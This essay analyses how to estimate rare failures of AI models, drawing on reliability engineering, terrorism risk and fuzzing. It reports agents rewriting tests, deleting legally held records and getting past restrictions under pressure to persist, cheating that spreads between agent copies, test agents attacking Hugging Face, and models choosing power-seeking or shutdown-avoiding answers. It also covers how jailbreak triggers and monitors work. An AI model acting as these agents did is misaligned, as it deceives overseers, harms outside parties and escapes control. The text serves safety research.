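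The same system flags conversations for later review but doesn't block them, so it doesn't prevent the first failures. Anthropic also acknowledges that the system can miss harmful activity, especially when someone deliberately tries to get past the safeguards. A false-positive rate of 1% could also create a lot of review work. If the rate applies to harmless conversations, a service with 50 million of them a day would flag half a million by mistake.

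A patch may also block the posted trigger but not similar ones. Zou and colleagues adapted one attack from task to task, which suggests that a small rewrite can sometimes make an old trigger work again. If blocking one version takes the developer a day and rewording it takes an attacker ten minutes, the patches will always be late. Developers can do better by training the model against a family of attacks, and the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 suggests that broader defences can work. But they can't update copies of a public-weight model that people have already downloaded.

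This assumes that the person who finds a trigger posts it. Someone who wants to use it for fraud has good reason to keep it secret and use it sparingly, so it causes fewer failures but keeps working for longer.

### Effort instead of time

Littlewood and colleagues propose measuring security by effort-to-breach, the work an attacker must do before succeeding, instead of time to failure, which reliability engineers often use for machines. They argue that time is rarely the right unit when failures come from deliberate attacks. A system can run indefinitely without a breach if nobody attacks it, so years without a breach are not evidence that it would withstand an attack.

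Effort in this sense includes money, skill and experience as well as the attacker's hours, and it counts work the system's owner never sees, such as practising on a different system. It also covers attacks that have no natural duration. A bribe takes a moment to offer, and its chance of success depends on its size. Someone who plants a secret weakness while building a system does almost all the work before the system goes into use, as does someone who trains a model to respond to a hidden password.

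Write E for the effort needed to achieve the next breach. The main quantity is then

R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the chance that the system is still unbreached after an attacker has spent effort e. If each attempt counts as one unit of effort, the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 mean that R falls from 95.3% after one attempt to 66.4% after ten and 37% after 100.

The number of attempts is a crude measure of effort, though. In the coding tests of Claude Opus 5, the automated attacker had already practised on the same tasks with earlier models, and the count of 200 attempts excludes that practice. Anthropic therefore regards its tests as generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and each further attempt raises the chance of detection. Someone who pastes in a trigger from a website makes one attempt with almost no effort, because someone else has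 already found the trigger. Littlewood and colleagues anticipated this when they noted that some vulnerabilities allow many easy breaches after the first, so that breaches come in clusters.

In the simplest reliability models, a system that hasn't failed yet is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first. The equivalent for security would be that an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded has the same chance of success with each further unit of effort. Littlewood and colleagues suggested that this chance should fall if attackers try their most promising ideas first and rise if they learn from their failures.

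For Claude Opus 4.5, the chance of success fell from 4.7% on the first attempt to an average of about 3.9% on each of the next nine and about 0.65% on each of the 90 after that. Easy targets drop out of the calculation once an attack on them succeeds, so the average would decline even if the chance stayed constant on every individual target, and could decline even if attackers were slowly getting better at each one. The decline therefore doesn't prove that attackers ran out of ideas or failed to learn. On a single hard target, a guided search such as multilevel splitting would make the chance rise.

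Littlewood and colleagues left several questions open, most of which still matter for AI. One is whether many small attacks are equivalent to a few large ones. They are equivalent in blind sampling, because only the total number of trials matters. But in the earlier splitting example, one searcher found about a hundred failures in 5,500 trials. A thousand people who split those trials without sharing results would almost certainly find none. If they pooled their results after every round, they could do as well as the single searcher. A forum where people discuss their near misses could therefore be dangerous before anyone on it has succeeded.

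They also asked whether a breach becomes certain with unlimited effort, or whether R(e) levels off above zero. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, takes it as known that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader replied that the paper he relied on was about a different kind of attack, and that models with another design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Tests with a limited budget can't settle the question. With its strongest safeguards on, Claude Opus 5 resisted ten attempts in each of 129 web-browsing tasks. By the rule of three, the same ten attempts could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar tasks, and the result doesn't show what would happen after a thousand.

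A third difficulty is that an attacker changes which inputs are likely. Reliability estimates normally assume a fixed operational profile, which gives the probability of each possible input. An attacker abandons approaches that fail and may invent others that nobody, including the system's owner, had imagined. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security never has a fixed profile. The natural rate is defined by such a profile, so even a precise measurement of it shows only how often people trigger failures without trying to.

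Owners still want to know how many breaches to expect in a year. To predict that, they need to estimate both how breaches depend on attackers' effort and how much effort attackers will decide to make that year. Littlewood and colleagues studied only the first, partly because data on attackers' effort are hard to get. They also thought it more natural to treat resistance to a given effort as a property of the system.

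### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts have argued about that second estimate for terrorism. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for complex systems such as nuclear power plants. An analyst lists the ways an accident could happen and combines the probability of each with the damage it would do. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security used a similar method to assess terrorism risks, including bioterrorism. Critics objected that terrorists choose their attacks, whereas pumps and valves fail without intent.

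*Nature Plays with Dice – Terrorists Do Not* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows that the best defence can depend on the kind of threat. Suppose a government can afford to protect only a port or a railway station. Without protection, a disaster would cause a loss of 100 at the port or 60 at the station. Protection would reduce the loss by 20 at the port or 50 at the station. If disasters happen by chance and are equally likely at both places, the government should protect the station, because that prevents more loss on average. If an attacker will strike wherever the loss is larger, it should protect the port, because that reduces the worst loss from 100 to 80.

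| Place protected | Loss at the port | Loss at the station | Average loss from chance | Loss from a strategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 80 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Station | 100 | 10 | 55 | 100 |

The government should protect the station if the threat is chance, because money spent there does the most good on average. That money is wasted against a strategist, who will attack the port instead. More generally, a defender should spend where it most reduces expected damage if the threat is chance, but should reduce the worst damage an attacker can still choose to do if the threat is a strategist.

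An AI developer has to protect against both accidental failures and deliberate attacks. For ordinary users, it makes sense to start with failures in the most common contexts. But the developer also has to fix the weakest remaining target, even if users would rarely reach it by accident, because an attacker can look for it. In the 14 computer tasks, for example, making the 13 resistant ones safer would not have stopped the attack that succeeded on the other one.

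Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended probabilistic methods against the critics of the bioterrorism assessment, though they didn't claim that one method would be enough. Officials have to divide a limited budget among many possible threats, so they need some way to compare them. In their view, analysts can use probabilities alongside models of how terrorists make decisions, so an adversary's freedom to choose isn't by itself a reason to stop estimating risk.

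*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues mainly that attackers can research their options before acting, and so may act on probabilities very different from the defender's, even if the defender's experts are unbiased and well calibrated. Suppose the experts correctly judge that one building in ten has a fatal weakness. They might then put the chance that an attack succeeds at 10%. But if the attackers inspect each building first and strike only the weak ones, nearly every attack will succeed. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that work well across the different probabilities an attacker might have, instead of relying on the defender's own best estimate.

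The tests of Claude Opus 5 show the same problem on a small scale. Someone who picked one of the 14 computer tasks at random would be right to estimate a 0.54% success rate per attempt, while an attacker who had discovered the weak task would be right to estimate 7.5%. Brown and Cox's objection is therefore hard to answer when a developer uses an average rate to forecast attackers' success, because attackers choose their targets using facts that the average leaves out.

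Their objection has less force against a conditional estimate, such as the chance that an attacker with a stated amount of skill and preparation breaks the weakest known task within 200 attempts. AI developers are in a much better position than terrorism analysts to make such an estimate, because they can attack their own systems thousands of times and count the successes, while analysts can't run such tests on a city. Developers can't use those tests to forecast how many people will try or how hard, and those people may well read the results before they start.

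## Agents that choose their own next situation

An AI agent can get into a rare situation without an attacker putting it there. Unlike a single question to a chatbot, a request to repair a program is only the beginning of the context. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again. After 50 rounds, most of its context consists of its own actions and their results. The whole sequence of observations and actions in one run is called the agent's trajectory.

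Fifty patients in a drug trial give 50 independent chances of a reaction, but the 50 rounds of an agent's trajectory aren't independent, because what the agent does in one round affects the situation it faces in the next. For example, an agent might misbehave only after failing the same test 20 times in a row. Hardly any conversations start in that state, so a developer who sampled users' opening requests would estimate a natural rate close to zero. But how often the agent reaches that state depends on the task. If it has a 50% chance of passing on each attempt, about one run in a million starts with 20 failures. If it has a 10% chance, about 12% of runs do. If the task is impossible, every run does unless the agent gives up first.

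### Which kind of success comes first

Suppose an agent keeps attempting a task until a test accepts its work. Each attempt has probability a of passing legitimately and probability b of passing because of a violation, in which the agent breaks a rule of the task, for example by rewriting the test. Otherwise, the attempt fails.

For a violation to end the run on attempt k, all k − 1 earlier attempts must have failed, so

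chance that a violation ends the run on attempt k = (1 − a − b)ᵏ⁻¹ × b

Adding this up over every k gives a geometric series with the sum

share of runs that end in a violation = b/(a + b)

There is also a shorter way to get this result. Failed attempts only delay the end of a run, so the outcome depends only on which kind of success comes first, and the odds are b to a.

The table shows the effect of the task's difficulty when b is always one in 10,000.

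| Chance of a legitimate success per attempt (a) | Average attempts per run | Runs that end in a violation | The same, with a limit of 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 909 | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 100% | 9.5% |

The agent's chance of a violation on any one attempt is the same in the first and third rows. But the task in the third row is a hundred times harder, so the agent makes about 90 times as many attempts, and about 90 times as many runs end in a violation.

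The drug-safety multiplication still works here if the developer counts attempts, rather than tasks, as exposures. A run takes 1/(a + b) attempts on average, and multiplying that by b gives b/(a + b) again. A developer who measured b on single attempts and multiplied it by 10,000 tasks would expect one violation, but there would be about 909 if the tasks were as hard as those in the third row and the agent had no limit on attempts.

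An agent that stops after n attempts, whatever happens, has a lower rate:

share of runs that end in a violation = b/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ]

When the task is impossible, a is zero and this becomes the blind-sampling formula, 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. The share is then 1% after 100 attempts and 63% after 10,000. On an easy task with a = 0.1, raising the limit from 100 attempts to 10,000 barely changes the share, because nearly every run has already ended. A developer who tests a more persistent agent only on tasks it can do will find it about as safe as the old one.

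### Giving up, refusing and learning

Real agents sometimes stop and report that they can't do the task. If the chance of this per attempt is g, the share of runs that end in a violation falls to b/(a + b + g). On an impossible task, with b still one in 10,000, a g of 1% keeps the share at about 1%, however many attempts the developer allows. In this model, an acceptable way to stop reduces violations as much as an equally likely legitimate solution does.

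In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tested what agents do when a is zero. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description of what the program should do. They told the agents to follow the description, so any run that passed the tests counted as a violation. GPT-5 passed 76% and 54% of the tasks in two sets based on realistic software projects with many files, and 2.9% in a set of self-contained programming problems.

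Giving agents a way to stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's violation rate from 54% to 9% and that of another OpenAI model, o3, from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. On one set of self-contained problems, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. On the realistic projects, a stricter prompt lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. So b depends on the model, its instructions and its task.

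Some refusals hold however often the agent tries again. If b is exactly zero for a task, more attempts add no risk. This may be why retries added little in *ImpossibleBench*. Allowing up to ten submissions instead of one raised the average violation rate from 33% to 38%, whereas ten independent submissions with a 33% chance each would have raised it to 98%. But an agent with access to the tests can run them many times before submitting, so a single submission may already include many retries.

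Zhong and colleagues also found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of harder ones, which counts against the simple formula. The likely explanation is that cheating also takes skill, because an agent has to understand a large program before it can find a shortcut through it. If b falls along with a as tasks get harder, the share of violations rises more slowly than in the table, or not at all.

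Learning can push b the other way during a run. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern of internal activity in three models that grows stronger as failures accumulate. On difficult or impossible programming tasks, it strengthened over the turns before the model cheated. Moderately weakening the pattern made one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, so it probably contributes to cheating in that model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern distinguished runs with cheating from honest successes but not from honest failures, so there it may indicate difficulty with the task without causing cheating.

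Even a modest rise in b adds up over a long run. If b starts at one in 10,000 and doubles every 100 attempts, an impossible task has a 27% chance of producing a violation within 500 attempts, compared with 5% if b stays constant. As in guided search, the fixed-chance formula underestimates the risk (adaptive bias). Learning can also raise a, and an agent that gets closer to a proper solution with each attempt may never need a shortcut.

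### Agents that keep trying

Developers make agents persistent to help them finish long tasks. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, measured the effect of persistence when a task has no solution within the rules. In one of their three tasks, an agent had to get a store of records below a size limit, but could do so only by deleting records under a legal hold. The researchers ran each of four models with and without pressure to persist, which consisted of a prompt to see the task through and up to six reminders, sent when the agent tried to stop early. This pressure raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%.

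The one commercial model had no violations in 48 runs without the extra prompting and 13 in 48 runs with it. Retrying alone could explain much of that increase. Six reminders give an agent up to seven attempts, and a constant 4.4% chance per attempt would produce a violation in 27% of runs. At that rate, 48 single-attempt runs would still produce no violations about one time in nine. The prompt may also have raised b directly, since it included an instruction not to leave the task unfinished.

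For the other three models, whose weights are public, the same calculation overestimates the rate. They broke the rules in 38.9% of runs without the extra prompting. Seven independent attempts at that rate would give 97%, but the measured rate was 68.8%. As in *ImpossibleBench*, some runs seem to stay within the rules despite repeated pressure.

Lee and colleagues then added simulated users who replied at each stage. When the user said they trusted the agent and told it to keep going, the three public-weight models broke the rules in 65.3% of runs. When the user asked why the agent had taken its last step, the rate was 41.7%, close to the rate without the extra prompting. The questioning user never mentioned safety or the rule. The replies were scripted and the three tasks were invented, so the size of the effect could be quite different with real users.

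OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the effect of persistence in an internal model designed to work unattended for very long periods. Earlier models went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it got past the restriction after about an hour. The agent also had conflicting instructions about where to publish its results in that case, and earlier models had given up on the part they couldn't do.

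OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that reviews whole trajectories. By 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no further serious cases of the model getting round safeguards. This is encouraging, but it covers only one closely watched deployment. Agents in a separate set of OpenAI tests caused a much larger incident that same month.

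### Runs that share what they find

Developers often run many copies of an agent at once. If the copies can see one another's work, one violation can lead to many, much as a trigger spreads among people once someone posts it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade cheating. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

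A shared record like this makes the number of violations vary widely from one run to the next. Suppose 1,000 agents are given impossible tasks, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way to cheat on its own. If they work separately, we should expect one violation on average. If they all see the first cheat and each copies it 94% of the time, there is a 37% chance of no violations and a 63% chance of more than 900, for an average of about 600. The original rate still helps predict whether an outbreak starts, but it is little help in predicting how large the outbreak will be.

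In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing one. Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A warning from an honest agent helped much more when the cheat had no label than after it had been marked as accepted in the record.

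The one Anthropic model that Vaid tested, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. By the rule of three, its cheating rate in that setting could still be as high as about 3.6%, but an outbreak of cheating is unlikely to spread when a model refuses this consistently. That consistency doesn't carry over to every kind of task. In *CheatBench* (2026), which compares nine agents across several kinds of cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall rate, 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, 77.9%. Agents that rarely cheated in one category sometimes cheated often in another.

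The largest known case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark in which an estimated 30–40% of the tasks could not be solved by the intended route. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated ended up on a shared message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a review by staff of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research.

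Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents were posting there. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack got under way soon took part. If the "tens of thousands" of agents in total means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of all agents joined. Neither percentage can be used to predict how many agents would join in a future test, because that depends heavily on whether the agents can reach one another.

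A smaller incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later that month shows the same clustering. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people or organisations. The agents had open internet access, the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its limits.

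Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and nine of the ten runs that included one. Those nine were about 21% of its 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such an action in one of 35 runs. The nine runs may amount to only one or two independent observations, because AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and reused things that an agent had left online. By contrast, nine reactions in 43 independent patients would give an epidemiologist a reasonable estimate of the rate.

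### From test conditions to ordinary use

The agents in these incidents were trying to succeed at a task, not looking for contexts that would make them misbehave, so grouping them with attackers who search for failures may seem misleading.

But the effect of a long run doesn't depend on the agent's aim. If each attempt has a chance c of causing a failure that does nothing for the task, such as accidentally deleting a user's photographs, the chance that this happens at least once before a legitimate success is c/(a + c), which has the same form as the earlier result. Trying to succeed matters when the agent learns, because an agent that adjusts after each failure gets better at whatever might pass the test. So b can rise during a run, but there is no particular reason for c to rise.

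The test conditions are a better reason for caution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Wijk and colleagues think the usual cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and found no clear sign of it outside testing. Multiplying ten in 122 by the number of agents that companies use would therefore not give a reliable estimate of how many would behave this way.

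Safeguards would lower b, but how much they help over a long run depends on whether the agent can continue after they catch a violation. Suppose b is one in 10,000, the task is impossible, and a filter independently blocks 99% of violations but lets the agent carry on. Then 1% of runs have an unblocked violation within 10,000 attempts, and 63% within a million. If the safeguard instead ends the run whenever it catches a violation, at most 1% of runs ever have an unblocked one, however long they last. The monitor that OpenAI added is closer to this second kind, since it can pause a session and alert the user. A filter that lets the agent carry on would work even less well if the agent learned from each block.

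The faulty prompts only partly excuse the agents' behaviour, because ordinary users also set impossible tasks, for instance when a file is missing, a password has expired or two instructions contradict each other. A task that is possible but too hard for the agent has much the same effect. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which logged 1,300 runs on 20 very long software tasks, no agent succeeded more than 30% of the time on its first run. At AISI, some agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so the lack of a solution doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

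To estimate a rate for ordinary use, a developer would have to treat possible and impossible tasks separately. As an illustration, say that one task in 100 is impossible within the rules and that 27% of those end in a violation, as they did for the commercial model with extra prompting. If 0.1% of all other tasks also end in one, then

overall rate = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 27% ≈ 0.37%

Nearly three-quarters of the violations come from the 1% of tasks that are impossible. A test set without impossible tasks would miss these violations and give a rate of 0.1%. A test set of only impossible tasks would give 27%, about 73 times the overall rate. *ImpossibleBench* and the experiments by Lee and colleagues use this second kind of test set, so they can provide the 27% figure but not the share of tasks that are impossible. None of these studies measured that share in ordinary use, and it probably differs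 a lot between, say, a travel agency and a software company.

The number of attempts per task is also changing. Lee and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that new users let its programming agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months. If a developer measured the violation rate per task on last year's shorter, more closely supervised runs, that rate could be too low this year, even if the chance of a violation on each attempt hasn't changed.

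## What developers learn by searching first

Developers can search for failures before anyone else has the model. They can run it on a million inputs chosen to make it fail, and if it fails on 1,000 of them, they have 1,000 examples to learn from, usually without harming anyone. A drug company can't seek out patients its drug will probably injure and test it on them. An ordinary trial exposes only a few thousand people, each of whom takes some risk and may need months of follow-up.

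A developer also learns more from each test. A model can start from exactly the same state every time, so the developer can measure an input's elicitation probability by sending it 1,000 times. A drug trial gets one result per patient, so researchers can't distinguish a patient who has a 1% risk but didn't react from one with no risk. Repeating the dose may not resolve this, because the first dose may change how the body responds to the second, as it does with abacavir.

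Agents with real tools are an exception, because testing them can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began as a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast. Their team at OpenAI instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a judge model mistook the imitation for the real thing 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without that access, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

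### Forecasting from a small sample

Even a million test inputs are few compared with the number a popular model receives in a year. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how bad the worst inputs in a large deployment will be from a much smaller sample. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of requests, say 1,000, from the same source as the requests expected in use.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of each one. Repeated sampling works but is expensive, so most of their experiments used the probability that the model assigned to one particular harmful text.
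3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line of the form

   ln(share of requests scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b

5. To forecast the worst of n requests, set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel, which makes the line in step 4 straight.

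On that line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log₁₀ p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1 in 100 requests have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 1 in 1,000 have a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the next two tenfold increases bring it to 2.25 and about 1.69.

| Requests | Elicitation probability at that level | Source |
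|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 49 | Forecast |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failure. According to the forecast, a deployment a hundred times larger should include a request that produces a failure about once in 49 tries.

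Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. In those tests, as noted earlier, 86% of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% of their forecasts of the worst request were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. But only 34% of the forecasts were underestimates, the more dangerous kind of error here, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

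The method did better at forecasting what share of requests would exceed an elicitation probability that none in the sample had exceeded. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average, while those from the bell curve were off by a factor of 2,000 or more. Most requests have very low elicitation probabilities, and a curve fitted to all of them apparently describes the few dangerous ones badly.

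The researchers also tested situations with no attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers then gave the same model these prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that answer were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model would do in a real job.

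The main limitation is that the sample and the deployment must come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed the number of requests but not their source, and their attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. They note that real attackers may adapt and that users may use a model in new ways. Their largest deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the sample. They think the line would extend to billions of requests, but checking would be too expensive. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast.

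Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also note that each point on the line is a different request, so the regular pattern may reflect how requests in a dataset vary more than how a model's answers vary in a given situation. Their method keeps the request fixed. They blend the model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, measure how often several blends comply, and extrapolate to the original model.

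To test the method, researchers took harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to pick out those it would answer at least once in 100,000 tries. They did this as well as direct sampling would, using up to 30 times fewer answers. The method needs a less safe version of the model, and it relies on an observed straight-line trend that may not hold elsewhere.

Forecasts of this kind can change which model looks safer. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when they always chose the most likely next word. After 10,000 random samples per request, Qwen's share was 64% and Llama's was 74%. A developer who expects a few determined users to keep retrying would want to know the figures for repeated sampling.

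### Deciding when to stop

If a search has found nothing so far, the developer has to decide whether to continue. Software engineers have the same problem with fuzzing, which is automated testing with large numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer can run forever, so engineers need a rule for stopping it.

One rule relies on an estimate that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, the two men worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, and Turing's estimators gave the probability of an event that had never occurred before. If n inputs have produced various kinds of result, and f₁ of those kinds have appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is

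chance that the next input shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n

For example, a developer might sort the failures in 100,000 sampled conversations into 30 kinds and find that eight of them occurred only once. The chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is then about 8 in 100,000.

The reasoning is simple. Shuffle the conversations and treat the last one as if it had only just arrived. It shows something new only if its kind of failure appears nowhere else in the sample, and eight of the 100,000 conversations are like that. In symbols, if kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of f₁/n is

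Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is the chance that an input shows kind i, multiplied by the chance that none of the other n − 1 inputs does.

In fuzzing, the kinds are usually parts of the program's code that an input can reach. If no bug has appeared yet, an input that triggers one would also count as new, so the chance of finding something new is an upper limit on the chance of finding a bug. Engineers can stop testing once the estimate falls below a threshold.

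All of this assumes that the inputs come from a fixed distribution, but many modern fuzzers change the distribution as they search. A greybox fuzzer makes small random changes to existing inputs, keeps the new inputs that reach new code, and then makes further changes to those. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular bug rises during the search, so the standard estimates of residual risk are systematically and substantially too low. An engineer who relies on them may stop when the search needs to run orders of magnitude longer.

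The earlier splitting example shows how this happens. With a natural failure rate of one in a million, about a third of searches would finish the fourth set, after 3,700 trials, without finding a failure. A developer who treated those trials as independent would use the rule of three to put the chance of failure on the next trial below about 1 in 1,200. The actual chance in the fifth set is about 1 in 100, 12 times that limit.

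Researchers have since found ways to reduce the error. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), Liyanage, Lee and colleagues shuffled the results within short stretches of a search, during which the fuzzer's behaviour hardly changes. The standard estimate works better on the shuffled results because they resemble independent draws. The estimates fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the length of the search on logarithmic scales, and the researchers extended that line to longer searches.

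Researchers ran 30 week-long searches on each of five programs to test a new method of predicting how fast a fuzzer would reach new code. On four of the programs, the method's error was at most a tenth of an existing method's. On the fifth, the difference was mostly not statistically significant. The new method needs some data first, and on one program it did slightly worse than the existing one for roughly the first 50 hours.

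*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) addresses the opposite error, in which the estimate is too high. Parts of a program are linked, so one unusual input can reach a thousand new parts at once, and Good–Turing counts every one of them. In the paper's example, the 100th input raises the number of parts seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one part seen exactly once. Three of the 100 inputs did, so their estimate is 3%.

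Lee and Böhme presented this correction at a conference in April 2026. On eight programs, its typical error was a fifth of Good–Turing's, and a tester who relied on Good–Turing would waste seven times as much time before stopping. Its error in estimating the chance of finding an actual bug was 10 to 100 times smaller. The theory behind the correction still assumes a fixed distribution, but in tests on fuzzers that learn, the correction reduced the error by up to a factor of ten.

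The standard estimate can be too low because the search adapts to earlier results, or too high because discoveries come in groups, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Code has definite parts to count, but with language models someone has to decide what counts as a new kind of misbehaviour. A developer who counts insults in French and German as separate kinds will have more kinds that occurred once, and so a higher estimate, than one who counts them together.

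### What a test result means

A test result has a different meaning depending on how the developer chose the inputs.

| | Failure found | No failure found |
|---|---|---|
| Blind sampling from ordinary use | The failure is possible, and its share of the sample estimates how often it happens in ordinary use. | The rate in ordinary use is probably below about 3/n. A searcher may still find a failure quickly. |
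| Guided search | The failure is possible, and somebody can reach it with about this much effort. It may be common or almost non-existent in ordinary use. | Somebody using the same methods and effort would probably fail too. A different method might succeed, and the failure may even be common in ordinary use. |

In the lower left case, Jones and colleagues warn that an optimiser can find failures too rare to come up in practice. Such a failure still matters if attackers can find it the same way. A search can also show how often a failure occurs, but only if it records how much it favoured each input or answer, as splitting and Angell and colleagues' reweighting method do.

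The comparison by Williams and colleagues shows how far apart the two kinds of result can be. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and graded the model's final answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI also has a set of challenging prompts, taken from real conversations because they had made models misbehave. The table compares GPT-5.4's failure rates on the analysed conversations and the challenging prompts.

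| Kind of content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 answers in real use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

The ratio differs between kinds of content, by twentyfold even among the first four rows, so a developer can't get the rate in real use by dividing every test result by the same number. Sexual content was eight times as common as violence in real use, although it appeared less than half as often on the challenging prompts.

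The last two rows show that a clean test result can mislead. The model produced no extremist content on the challenging prompts, yet at the measured rate a service that gives 50 million answers a day would produce about 2,300 extremist answers daily. A model can learn to handle the prompts that earlier models failed on and still fail on others, as Uesato and colleagues found when they reran old failures on their simulated agents.

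Williams and colleagues predicted the rates better by taking conversations with an older model, removing its last answer and having the new model write a replacement. When the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least half from one model to the next, this simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rate was typically off by a factor of 1.5.

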